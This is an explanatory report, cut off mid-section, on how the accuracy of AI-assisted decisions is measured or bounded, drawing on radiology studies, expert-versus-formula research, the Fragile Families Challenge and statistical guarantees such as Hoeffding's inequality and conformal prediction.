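# When AI-assisted decisions can be relied on, and whether their accuracy can be derived from theory or only measured

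## What it means to rely on an AI-assisted decision

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes with access to an AI system's output on the case. The person makes the final decision and may follow the output, ignore it or weigh it with other information. Radiologists, judges, loan officers and child-protection workers all make such decisions to some extent. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual argument for this arrangement, which is that full automation is often undesirable in such fields for safety, ethical and legal reasons, and unaided human judgement can be inaccurate. The paper, a survey of over 100 others, also found no common framework for applying results from one task, or one kind of AI output, to another.

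A toddler who arrives at an emergency department with belly pain may have intussusception, in which one length of bowel slides into the next and can lose its blood supply. Ultrasound detects more than 97% of cases, but many hospitals have nobody to perform it around the clock, so doctors usually start with an X-ray, which shows the condition poorly. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists read the X-rays of 158 such children, 49 of whom had the condition according to a same-day ultrasound. Six months later, the radiologists read the same X-rays again, this time alongside an AI system's score for each one and a heat map of the regions that had most influenced that score.

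The ultrasound result is the ground truth in this study. Ground truth means the correct answer for a case, as an outcome, a test or an agreed standard later establishes it. Accuracy is the share of cases in a stated class in which a prediction or decision matches the ground truth. The study yields three accuracies (those for the radiologists follow by arithmetic from the published rates):

| | Accuracy | Ill children detected | Other children cleared |
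|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 68.6% | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Radiologists with the AI | 78.9% | 47.6% | 93.0% |

The radiologists were ten points more accurate with the AI than without it, which would count as a success if that were the only comparison, but the AI alone was more accurate still. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms; the radiologists detected no more of the ill children than before.

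The study does not show complementarity, which some authors call synergy, where a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human-AI teams did not, on average, outperform the better of their two members. Complementarity is also only a relative standard, so an unskilled person and a bad system can meet it and still be inaccurate.

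The three overall accuracies don't show how the final decisions came about. In any one case, the human's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations, called reliance patterns. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, counted these patterns in seven clinical data sets in which clinicians first judged alone, then saw the AI's output, then decided. In one data set, radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI. In 284 readings the radiologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the radiologist switched to the right answer in only 46. In 223 readings the radiologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the radiologist gave up the right answer in 21. A handful of changes in cases where the two had agreed reduced the net gain from 25 to 15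 correct readings out of 1,548, so accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, while the AI alone reached 80%. Cabitza and Campagner (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, call the neglect of good advice, the main error here, "disuse", and over-reliance on the system "misuse".

### System, cases and protocol

Accuracy is defined only for a particular combination of system, class of cases and protocol, so none of these percentages is a property of the software or the radiologists alone.

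The class of cases matters even within one branch of medicine. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, reports that commercial software for reading bone X-rays detected between 87% and 92% of fractures, but in one emergency-department sample it detected 60% of dislocations and 25% of joint effusions (fluid in the joint). A buyer who knew only the fracture figure would badly overestimate how well the tool detects these other conditions. Such problems often take the form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers tested a system and those on which people use it. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of one such shift on their software, which they scored by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen ill child above a randomly chosen child without the condition. That chance averaged 93% on children held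 back from the development data and 84% at two hospitals whose data played no part in development.

The protocol is the set of rules for how a human sees the AI's output and reaches the final decision, including whether the person must commit to a judgement first and who or what settles a disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the common protocol, in which the AI advises and the human accepts or rejects the advice, with one that collects the two judgements independently and then combines them. It reports higher accuracy for the independent version. Changing the protocol can also reduce one type of error while increasing another. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) combined the separate findings of an AI and an emergency physician on 920 patients' chest X-rays.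 The combined findings included more of the abnormalities present, but also more false alarms.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that developers pair every accuracy figure with a realistic test set and a description of the test method. It also recommends that they consider how people and the AI work together when measuring accuracy.

### What a positive result is worth

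The prevalence, which is the share of ill people among those tested, affects what a doctor can conclude from a test's accuracy. A test with 90% sensitivity (it is positive for 90% of the ill) and 90% specificity (it is negative for 90% of the healthy) has an accuracy of 0.9*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) at prevalence *p*, which is 0.9 for every *p*.

Now give the test to 1,000 patients, half of them ill. It is positive for 450 of the ill and for 50 of the healthy, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. Give it instead to 1,000 people of whom 1%, or 10, are ill. It is positive for 9 of the ill, and for 99 of the 990 healthy. Of 108 positive results 9 are right, about 8%. In general the chance that a positive result is right, its positive predictive value, is

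0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

In the low-prevalence group, the test is still 90% accurate, but a doctor who reads that figure as the chance that a patient with a positive result is ill overestimates that chance by a factor of eleven. The chance that a negative result is right is 99.9%. These two chances, the positive and negative predictive values, are easy to confuse. Lee and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 90.8% and a negative predictive value of 66.7% for their software, but the counts in their study give the reverse.

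Screening programmes work at the unfavourable end of this scale. In eastern Taiwan, trained non-specialists photographed people's mouths with handheld devices, and AI software red-flagged any finding that seemed to need a specialist. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software was 98.5% accurate over 4,000 findings. Only 16 of those findings were high-risk. The software raised 68 red flags, of which 12 were correct. Software that never raised a flag would have been 99.6% accurate but would have missed all 16 high-risk findings.

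The worked example is simplified in that it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test from a high-prevalence population typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a low-prevalence one. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives one reason, which is that ill people in one population may be more severely ill than those in another, and severe disease is easier to detect. So sensitivity and specificity, from which one would calculate accuracy, also depend on the class of cases.

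### Errors of unequal cost

Accuracy counts all errors equally. For the toddlers, a false alarm means an unnecessary ultrasound, while a miss can mean a perforated bowel. Suppose a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. Over the study's 474 readings, the radiologists missed 74 cases and raised 75 false alarms without the AI, and missed 77 and raised 23 with it. The total harm was therefore 74*k* + 75 without the AI and 77*k* + 23 with it. For anyone who puts *k* above about 17, the AI made the radiologists' decisions worse, even though it made them more accurate. The three extra misses could easily be due to chance, so the threshold of 17 shouldn't be treated as a finding. But whether the AI helped still depends on *k*, which no accuracy figure includes. For this reason, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which offers statistical methods for comparing human decisions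 with and without AI recommendations, allows for different loss functions, that is, different weights on the two errors.

An AI's stated confidence is also useful when one kind of error is worse than another. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. If a system's probabilities of illness are calibrated, and missing an illness is *k* times as bad as ordering an unnecessary ultrasound, a doctor can order the ultrasound whenever the probability exceeds 1/(*k* + 1), which is just under 5% for *k* = 20. But calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. A program that gave every child in the study a 31% chance of illness, the share who were ill, would be perfectly calibrated there but wouldn't help a doctor tell which children were ill.

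Deciding well is also different from being right. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of an insurer choosing which claims to send for specialist review. A claim that looked routine on all the available evidence may turn into an expensive lawsuit, and a careless choice may do no harm. Outcomes are evidence about the quality of a decision, but any single outcome also depends on luck. Luck tends to average out over many cases, which is one reason to speak of the accuracy of a class of decisions.

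### What a theory of accuracy could do

In an experiment, researchers measure accuracy after the decisions are made, by collecting judgements, obtaining the ground truth and counting how many judgements match it. Ferrario and colleagues point out that this figure does not exist at the moment of decision; if the ground truth were available then, nobody would need the AI. A theory would derive accuracy from quantities that people can know earlier, such as the AI's error rate on similar cases or the extent to which human and AI make the same mistakes. The central question is how far any theory can do this for AI-assisted decisions, and how much someone has to measure afresh for each system and each use.

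This report uses two working definitions. Expected accuracy is the accuracy that someone derives for a class of cases before knowing their outcomes. Verifiable accuracy is the accuracy that someone can confirm, by outcomes or by checking, with the resources available in that setting. Other sources use the words differently. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), which reports an experiment on lie detection, uses "expected AI accuracy" for what participants believed about the AI. On average, they expected it to judge three transcripts in five correctly, whether its real quality was low, medium or high. The EU's AI Act is closer to the definition used here. Its transparency rule, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the accuracy found in testing "and which can be expected", with any foreseeable circumstances that may alter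 it. The rule therefore requires a forecast of the AI's accuracy, but not of the final decision's accuracy.

It can be hard to verify whether an AI-assisted decision was correct. In the Taiwanese screening programme, a biopsy of every lesion was neither feasible nor ethical, so Liu and colleagues used the consensus of three specialists as ground truth. The specialists had seen the AI's output before they judged, so agreement with their consensus may overstate the software's accuracy. In other settings, ground truth is missing because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, a problem called selective labels. For example, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail will never learn whether that defendant would have fled. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) therefore separates studies in which the outcome is independent of the decision from those in which it is not.

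At a minimum, a theory could give a lower bound on the accuracy of AI-assisted decisions. Campagner and colleagues prove such a bound under three assumptions: the human and the AI are each right more than half the time, on both ill and healthy people; their errors are independent; and the final decision follows them whenever they agree. The final decision is then right in more than a quarter of cases, because the human and the AI are both right at least that often. The bound is correct, but it is lower than the 50% accuracy of a coin flip, which shows how little follows from such weak assumptions.

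A theory could also give conditions for improvement without predicting how large the improvement will be. Under the same rule about agreement, Campagner and colleagues show that the final decision is more accurate than either party alone exactly when, in cases of disagreement, decisions that side with the human are right more often than wrong, and so are decisions that side with the AI. To check this, someone has to count reliance patterns, which requires the ground truth, so conditions of this sort seem better suited to explaining an improvement than to predicting one.

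A more ambitious kind of theory predicts accuracy from features of the task and the system. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives a formula for the accuracy of a person with AI assistance from the AI's accuracy and its metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well its stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The formula implies that people can do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence is more informative, and an experiment with perceptual judgements supported this. But the experimenters could set both inputs themselves, so it remains unclear whether such a formula would hold for, say, a tired radiologist.

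Finally, one could use a theory to infer reliability instead of deriving a number. Reliability is the tendency of a way of deciding to give right answers across the kinds of case in which it is used. A reliability indicator is a feature of a system, or of the practice around it, that is evidence of reliability but not proof. Ferrario and colleagues list past complementarity, validation at outside sites, training in the system's typical failures, and monitoring after each update as indicators. Inferring reliability from them gives a degree of confidence, whereas a hospital might have wanted a percentage. But patients and regulators can make the inference too, and they seldom have labelled cases to count.

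## Experts, formulas and outcomes that resist prediction

The first systematic evidence on when to trust a judgement came from comparisons of experts with statistical formulas. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a formula for predicting which Illinois prisoners would violate their parole. It gave each man one point for every favourable factor out of 21, including his age, type of offence and whether he had held a job. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts how Burgess compared the formula with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. The first psychiatrist was right in 85% of the cases where he predicted success, meaning that the man would keep to his parole, and in 30% of those where he predicted a violation. The second was right in 80% and 51% of such cases. The formula, which predicted success for anyone with at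 least ten points, was right in 86% and 51%. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies to see whether an expert or a formula predicts better when both have the same data about a case and the outcome has only a few possible values. He thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the experts had.

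Later reviews reached similar results with many more studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour, and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were clearly better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no substantial difference in the other 65. A 2006 meta-analysis covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured the formulas and 10% the experts. Experts therefore seldom beat formulas by much. Since a formula is usually cheaper to apply, there is often reason to use one even when it is only as accurate as an expert.

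### Why the formulas win

Part of the explanation is that people are good at choosing relevant information and bad at combining it. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example from Dawes's own psychology department, which had admitted graduate students based on a committee's ratings. Some years later, the faculty rated how well 111 of these students had turned out. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that combined a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college, with weights fitted to the data, reached 0.38. When Dawes put the three factors on a common scale and gave them equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.48.

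Equal weights can do better than weights fitted to the data, because fitted weights also fit chance patterns in a small sample, and those patterns don't recur among new students. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per factor to do better than equal ones. Equal weights avoid this error, but they depend on someone choosing sensible factors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, which experts do well.

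The committee's 0.19 deserves some caution. Dawes could compute it for only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. It also covers only admitted students, a problem known as selective labels, so it doesn't count any weak applicants whom the committee correctly rejected.

Other studies more cleanly separate choosing information from combining it. In one that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the doctors' recorded features did. In another study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, using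 no information about the true diagnoses, and 26 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The likely reason is that a clinician may judge the same case differently on different occasions, whereas the model applies the clinician's own policy the same way every time.

There is also a mathematical reason, which Recht develops from decision theory. Put everyone with the same recorded features into one group. Let *w* be the group's share of all cases, and *q* the share of the group who have the outcome, say reoffending. A method that uses only these features has no basis for treating members of the group differently, so it does best by predicting whichever result is more common. It will then be right for a share max(*q*, 1 − *q*) of the group. Over all groups, the highest achievable accuracy is

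Σ *w* · max(*q*, 1 − *q*).

If half of all prisoners belong to a group in which 80% reoffend, and the other half to a group in which 30% do, the best possible accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 75%. An expert with the same data can beat 75% only by luck. A formula that uses past rates will reach it if there are enough past cases and the future resembles the past. Recht therefore argues that statistical rules win "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. This argument explains why experts can't do better than the best formula. Explaining why they so often do worse requires the evidence that they judge inconsistently and combine information poorly.

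### The broken leg

Meehl saw that an expert might know something the formula leaves out. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will predict that he stays at home, and will almost certainly be right.

The limit in Recht's argument still applies to the expert here. The broken leg puts this Friday in a different and much smaller group, in which the professor hardly ever goes out. More information makes the groups finer and raises the best possible accuracy. So the case for keeping a human in the decision depends heavily on whether the human has relevant information that the formula lacks.

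Meehl replied that one can count how often such exceptions turn out to be right. Suppose the formula is right on 90 of 100 Fridays, and an expert overrides it on 20 of them but is right to do so on only 5. The expert corrects 5 errors and introduces 15 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. To improve accuracy, the expert must be right in more than half of the overrides, although the professor stays at home on only one Friday in ten. Overrides based on a broken leg would easily meet this threshold, but those based on an impression that the professor looked tired at lunch may well not. Campagner and colleagues formalise the broken-leg case as a non-zero chance that the human is right where the AI is wrong, among both ill and healthy people, but as the example shows, a non-zero chance is not enough for overrides to improve accuracy.

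### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Some experts have remarkable intuitions. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who went through particular incidents with them found that the nurses were relying on real signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

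Klein had spent much of his career studying successes like this, while Kahneman had spent much of his studying the errors of intuitive judgement. They expected to disagree about when to trust professional intuition, but arrived at the same two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. An infant with an infection shows early signs, and the nurse soon finds out whether she was right. Share picking meets both conditions less well, because publicly available information offers hardly any valid cues to a share's future price, and traders can mistake a run of luck for skill.

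Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for settings in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. For example, an early twentieth-century physician believed that he could tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected the patients he had picked out, which made his record look excellent.

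The conditions apply to tasks, not whole professions. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. People are poor at noticing when they have moved from one kind of task to the other, so Kahneman and Klein advise against using an expert's confidence as evidence and recommend looking at the environment and the expert's history of learning in it.

Kahneman and Klein don't take the studies that Grove and colleagues collected as evidence that experts are incompetent, because most of them concerned noisy or very complex situations in which the available cues are weak. Formulas do better than experts there because statistical analysis can detect weak cues and formulas apply them consistently, though their predictions are still often wrong. Kahneman and Klein add that algorithms also do better in highly predictable settings, such as automatic airport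 trains, where people fail only because their attention lapses. They know of no study comparing experts with formulas in which the experts missed a strong, valid cue that the formula used.

### Whether the conditions carry over to AI

An AI system trained on past records also learns from cues and feedback, so we can apply the same two conditions to it, with a change to the first. No system can learn a regularity that doesn't exist, but an AI can use regularities too weak for a person to notice, so it can do better than chance where intuition is worthless. However, the regularity has to be present in the records. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) points out that a doctor sees a patient's physical condition and a judge talks to the defendant, and that much of what they learn is hard to codify. The neonatal ward could be a regular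 environment for the nurse and a much less regular one for a system that receives only the chart.

How much this matters depends on the system. Rastogi and colleagues mostly had in mind models trained on many past instances of one task, with a fixed set of facts about each instance. Recht observes that large language models can now process detailed health records, so machines can use far more of what people write down. A model could now read a note that Professor Glotz has broken his leg, and if it has learned from general text, it may also connect broken legs with staying at home. This reduces the number of broken-leg cases, though an expert may still know things that nobody has written down.

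The second condition, good feedback, can fail even when a training set contains more cases than any doctor sees in a lifetime, each with its outcome, because the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters. Rastogi and colleagues cite a system that US hospitals used to identify patients who needed extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need, because the records contained costs but not need. As a result, decisions about care were worse for Black patients than for white patients. Much like the typhoid physician, the system would have looked good if tested against the recorded costs. Selective labels cause similar problems, for example when a bank trains a system only on the loans it granted.

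So the two conditions are necessary for an AI as well, but they aren't enough. Most of what is missing appears in Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building an algorithm: confidence that the list of variables is adequate, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. They also want people to keep monitoring the algorithm, but warn that people become less vigilant once it is in charge. A hospital could check most of these requirements before it had a single outcome from its own patients. But even if they were met, it wouldn't know whether to expect 70% accuracy or 95%.

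### Six outcomes that nobody predicted well

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes using good data and modern methods. The data came from a study that had followed thousands of families, each with a child born in a large US city around 2000, through interviews, home visits and tests. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9 (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The researchers then predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

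Participants trained their models on the true outcomes for half of the families. The organisers withheld the other outcomes and used some of them for the final scoring. This design guards against two common weaknesses of such research. A team couldn't do well by fitting its model to chance patterns in the final test data, because it never had that data. It would also be hard to blame a poor overall result on one team's lack of skill, because 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of them using machine learning.

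The organisers scored predictions by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a forecaster who predicts the training average for every family:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from predicting the average).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average. At 0.05, it is about 2.5% smaller.

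R² is a more demanding measure here than accuracy. If few families are evicted, a forecast of "no eviction" for everyone is highly accurate, but its R² is slightly below zero. In the Challenge, the largest errors for eviction, job loss and job training came from the families that had experienced these events, who are the families a support programme would want to find.

The best entries were also only slightly better than a simple baseline, a standard regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and a measurement of the outcome, or a closely related one, at age 9. The baseline beat many of the 160 entries. This would probably not have surprised Dawes, since an expert had chosen the four variables and a simple formula had combined them.

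The teams used varied methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Combining the entries, which often helps when models make different mistakes, did not substantially improve the predictions. All the teams predicted many families well and a few badly, often those whose children had unusually high or low grades. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method.

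Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers ask, before adopting a complex predictive model, whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the purpose, whether the model is more accurate than a simple one or the experts already doing the job, and whether any improvement is worth its cost. They limit their own result to six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of people, so a child-protection agency with different records might get more or less accurate predictions.

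### A ceiling that has to be estimated

The Challenge suggests that the problem, rather than the system, can set a limit on accuracy. That limit always depends on what information one has. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a version of this point in 1942, in a passage that Meehl quotes. He wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because someone who knew all the causes at work in his life could predict his future perfectly. That may be true, but nobody has that information, and the 80% figure describes what one can predict without it.

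The ceiling was easy to calculate for the two groups of prisoners because each group contained many people. The Challenge had 12,942 variables, so almost every family was unique. Applying the same formula to it afterwards would put one family with one outcome in each group and give a "best possible" accuracy of 100%, regardless of how well anyone could have predicted those outcomes.

Researchers therefore usually estimate the ceiling from the best result anyone has achieved. Luck aside, the true ceiling can't be lower than that result, but it can be higher. Some of the remaining errors arise because the variables leave out things that affect the outcome, and no method can remove those. Others arise because the teams failed to learn patterns that the variables do contain. The agreement among 160 teams is some evidence that missed patterns account for little of the error. But all the teams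 trained on the outcomes of the same 2,100 or so families, with about six times as many variables as families. If that is too few families to reveal a pattern, every team would have missed it.

More families or a better method could uncover such a pattern, which would raise the estimate without changing the ceiling. New variables, such as the genetic and geographic information that the organisers left out to protect the families' privacy, could raise the ceiling. Better measurement of the outcomes could also help, because the families reported the outcomes themselves and some of what looks like unpredictability may be misreporting.

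Experts' failure to forecast political events is weaker evidence that the events can't be predicted than Kahneman and Klein take it to be. They discuss a long study by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. They concluded in 2009 that the task was "simply impossible", because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which makes it plausible that small accidents can have enormous effects. But on their own account, people often miss weak regularities that a statistical method can use. A fairer test is to put the same questions to other forecasters, including AI systems, before the events happen. For an AI system, the events must also come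 after its training data ends, or it may have learned the answers. A forecaster who consistently did better than the newspaper readers would show that the events were at least partly predictable.

Kahneman and Klein have a stronger argument about share prices, because it doesn't depend on evidence that forecasters have failed. If public information showed that a share was going to rise, traders would buy it until the price reflected that information. Theory therefore limits how accurately anyone can predict share prices from public information. The argument assumes that traders find and act on the information quickly, and it doesn't apply to someone with private knowledge. It also assumes that acting on a successful prediction removes the pattern behind it, which isn't true of most problems in medicine and law. A tumour doesn't become harder to predict because doctors have learned to predict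 it, so the limit on diagnostic accuracy has to come from data.

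## What mathematics can guarantee about an AI's accuracy

A doctor needs to know how accurate an AI's next diagnoses will be, but the available data come from past patients. Several theorems give guarantees about future accuracy based on past data, and each requires an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones. In general, the stronger the assumption, the fewer confirmed diagnoses of new patients the guarantee requires.

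### Assuming nothing

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, concern what a learning method can achieve if nothing is known about that relation. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. Always predicting "tasty" gives no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Each of the 128 possible methods gives the same spread of results, including the method of expecting each day to repeat the day before. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected accuracy of 50%.

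But treating all histories as equally likely is itself an assumption, and a strange one, because it means that the past never carries any information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified it. They defend the weaker claim that every method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. In one textbook version, if a method learns from a sample no larger than half the number of possible cases, there is always a situation in which its expected error is above 25%, although another method would make no errors.

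Every learning method needs a bias towards some patterns over others, and its accuracy depends on whether the world contains those patterns. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks have biases that suit it. This is a good reason to expect neural networks to learn something useful from X-rays, but a hospital can't use it to calculate how accurate a network will be. Other theorems use measures of a network's complexity to limit the gap between its error on training data and its error on new cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) notes that these limits are typically loose compared with the true error.

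Accuracy can still be measured. Even if every method were right half the time, a fair test would give the correct figure of about 50%.

### Random test cases

For a fair test, the assumption is that testers draw cases at random, independently of one another, from the same population as the cases in which people will use the system, and that they know the ground truth for each. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how misleading the test can be. With *n* test cases, the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by *ε* or more is at most

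2 · exp(−2*nε*²).

Setting this to 5% and solving for *ε* gives a margin of √(ln 40 / 2*n*). For 1,000 cases the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so if a system is right in 900 of them, its true accuracy lies between 85.7% and 94.3%, with 95% confidence. This confidence describes the procedure, meaning that at most 5% of tests run this way will give a range that misses the true accuracy. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

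The same formula applies to decisions made by software, by a radiologist or by a radiologist using software, as long as people decide in the test as they will in practice. The study of toddlers with belly pain had 158 X-rays, which gives a margin of 10.8 points, so the AI's true accuracy could be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The study's 474 radiologist readings don't justify a narrower margin, because they came from three people reading the same 158 X-rays and so weren't independent.

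Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true accuracy, which makes it unnecessarily cautious when errors are rare. A system with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of making no errors in *n* cases, and this chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So if a system makes no errors in *n* cases, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A perfect score on the 158 X-rays would only show that the error rate was below 1.9%. To show that a system makes fewer than 1 error per 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses the same rule to plan its tests. It estimates that to claim an agent causes damage in under 1% of runs, it would need a few hundred runs without damage in each test condition.

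The guarantee assumes that testers settle on the system before they test it. If they try 100 versions on the same 1,000 cases and keep the one with the best score, that score may be due to luck. For 95% confidence in all 100 scores at once, the margin of error has to widen from 4.3 points to 6.4. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies this idea to rules that decide which of an AI's answers are released. Experts grade answers from pilot tasks, and a statistical test covers all the candidate rules at once. From the rules that pass, the method selects the one that appears to automate the most work. The organisation can choose, for example, to be 95% confident that no more than 2% of the released answers are wrong.

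Testing until the results look good also invalidates the guarantee, because the testers may stop during a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next case triggers a failure nobody has seen before, and this bound stays valid whenever the testers stop. Without further assumptions, testers cannot set a useful bound before they see the data, because a system might have a great many possible failures, each so rare that a test of any planned length would miss nearly all of them. The method therefore recalculates the bound during testing, and the testers stop once it falls below a threshold they chose beforehand.

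Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating an error rate of 1 in 100,000 with a typical sampling error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs. To reduce this number, they used the fact that a language model's failures often cluster on particular inputs. They tested three small models on school maths problems whose names and numbers could vary. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by one model, gpt-oss-20b, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

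The method looks for clusters of risky inputs, tests them more heavily and then corrects for the extra testing. If risky inputs make up 1% of the population but half of the test, each failure among them counts as 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth, of a failure. In the best case, this reduced the number of runs by a factor of 156. It also showed that, of two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on one type of maths problem, one failed 2.4 times as often as the other, a difference that ordinary tests would miss. A computer can generate endless maths problems along with their answers, but this kind of testing would be harder in a hospital, which has to wait for patients and may need an ultrasound or a biopsy to establish each correct answer.

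### Ranges that contain the answer

Conformal prediction needs only a slightly weaker assumption than Hoeffding's inequality, namely that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Instead of estimating how often a prediction is right, it widens each prediction into a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will reduce their blood pressure. For ranges that are right 90% of the time, the common "split" version works as follows:

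1. Fit any model to half of the past patients, so that it predicts the reduction from age, symptoms and so on.
2. Apply the model to the other half, say 99 patients, and record how far off it is for each.
3. Sort these 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 6 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, give a range from 6 mmHg below the model's prediction to 6 mmHg above it.

The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90. If it does, the range contains the true value. In general, for a coverage of 1 − *α* with *n* patients in the second half, one uses the error ranked (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For 90% coverage with fewer than nine patients, that rank doesn't exist, so the range has to be infinite.

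The guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model will give very wide ranges, so high coverage does not mean high accuracy. For diagnoses, the same approach gives a list of possible conditions that includes the right one 90% of the time, and the doctor still has to choose from the list.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 patients that the doctor might have used. With any particular set, coverage among future patients will typically be about three points higher or lower. More patients in the second half would reduce this variation.

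### Why no guarantee covers every individual

A coverage of 90% overall is compatible with very different results for different people. Suppose that the ranges are right for 98% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the population, and for 58% of the remaining fifth. Overall coverage is then

0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%.

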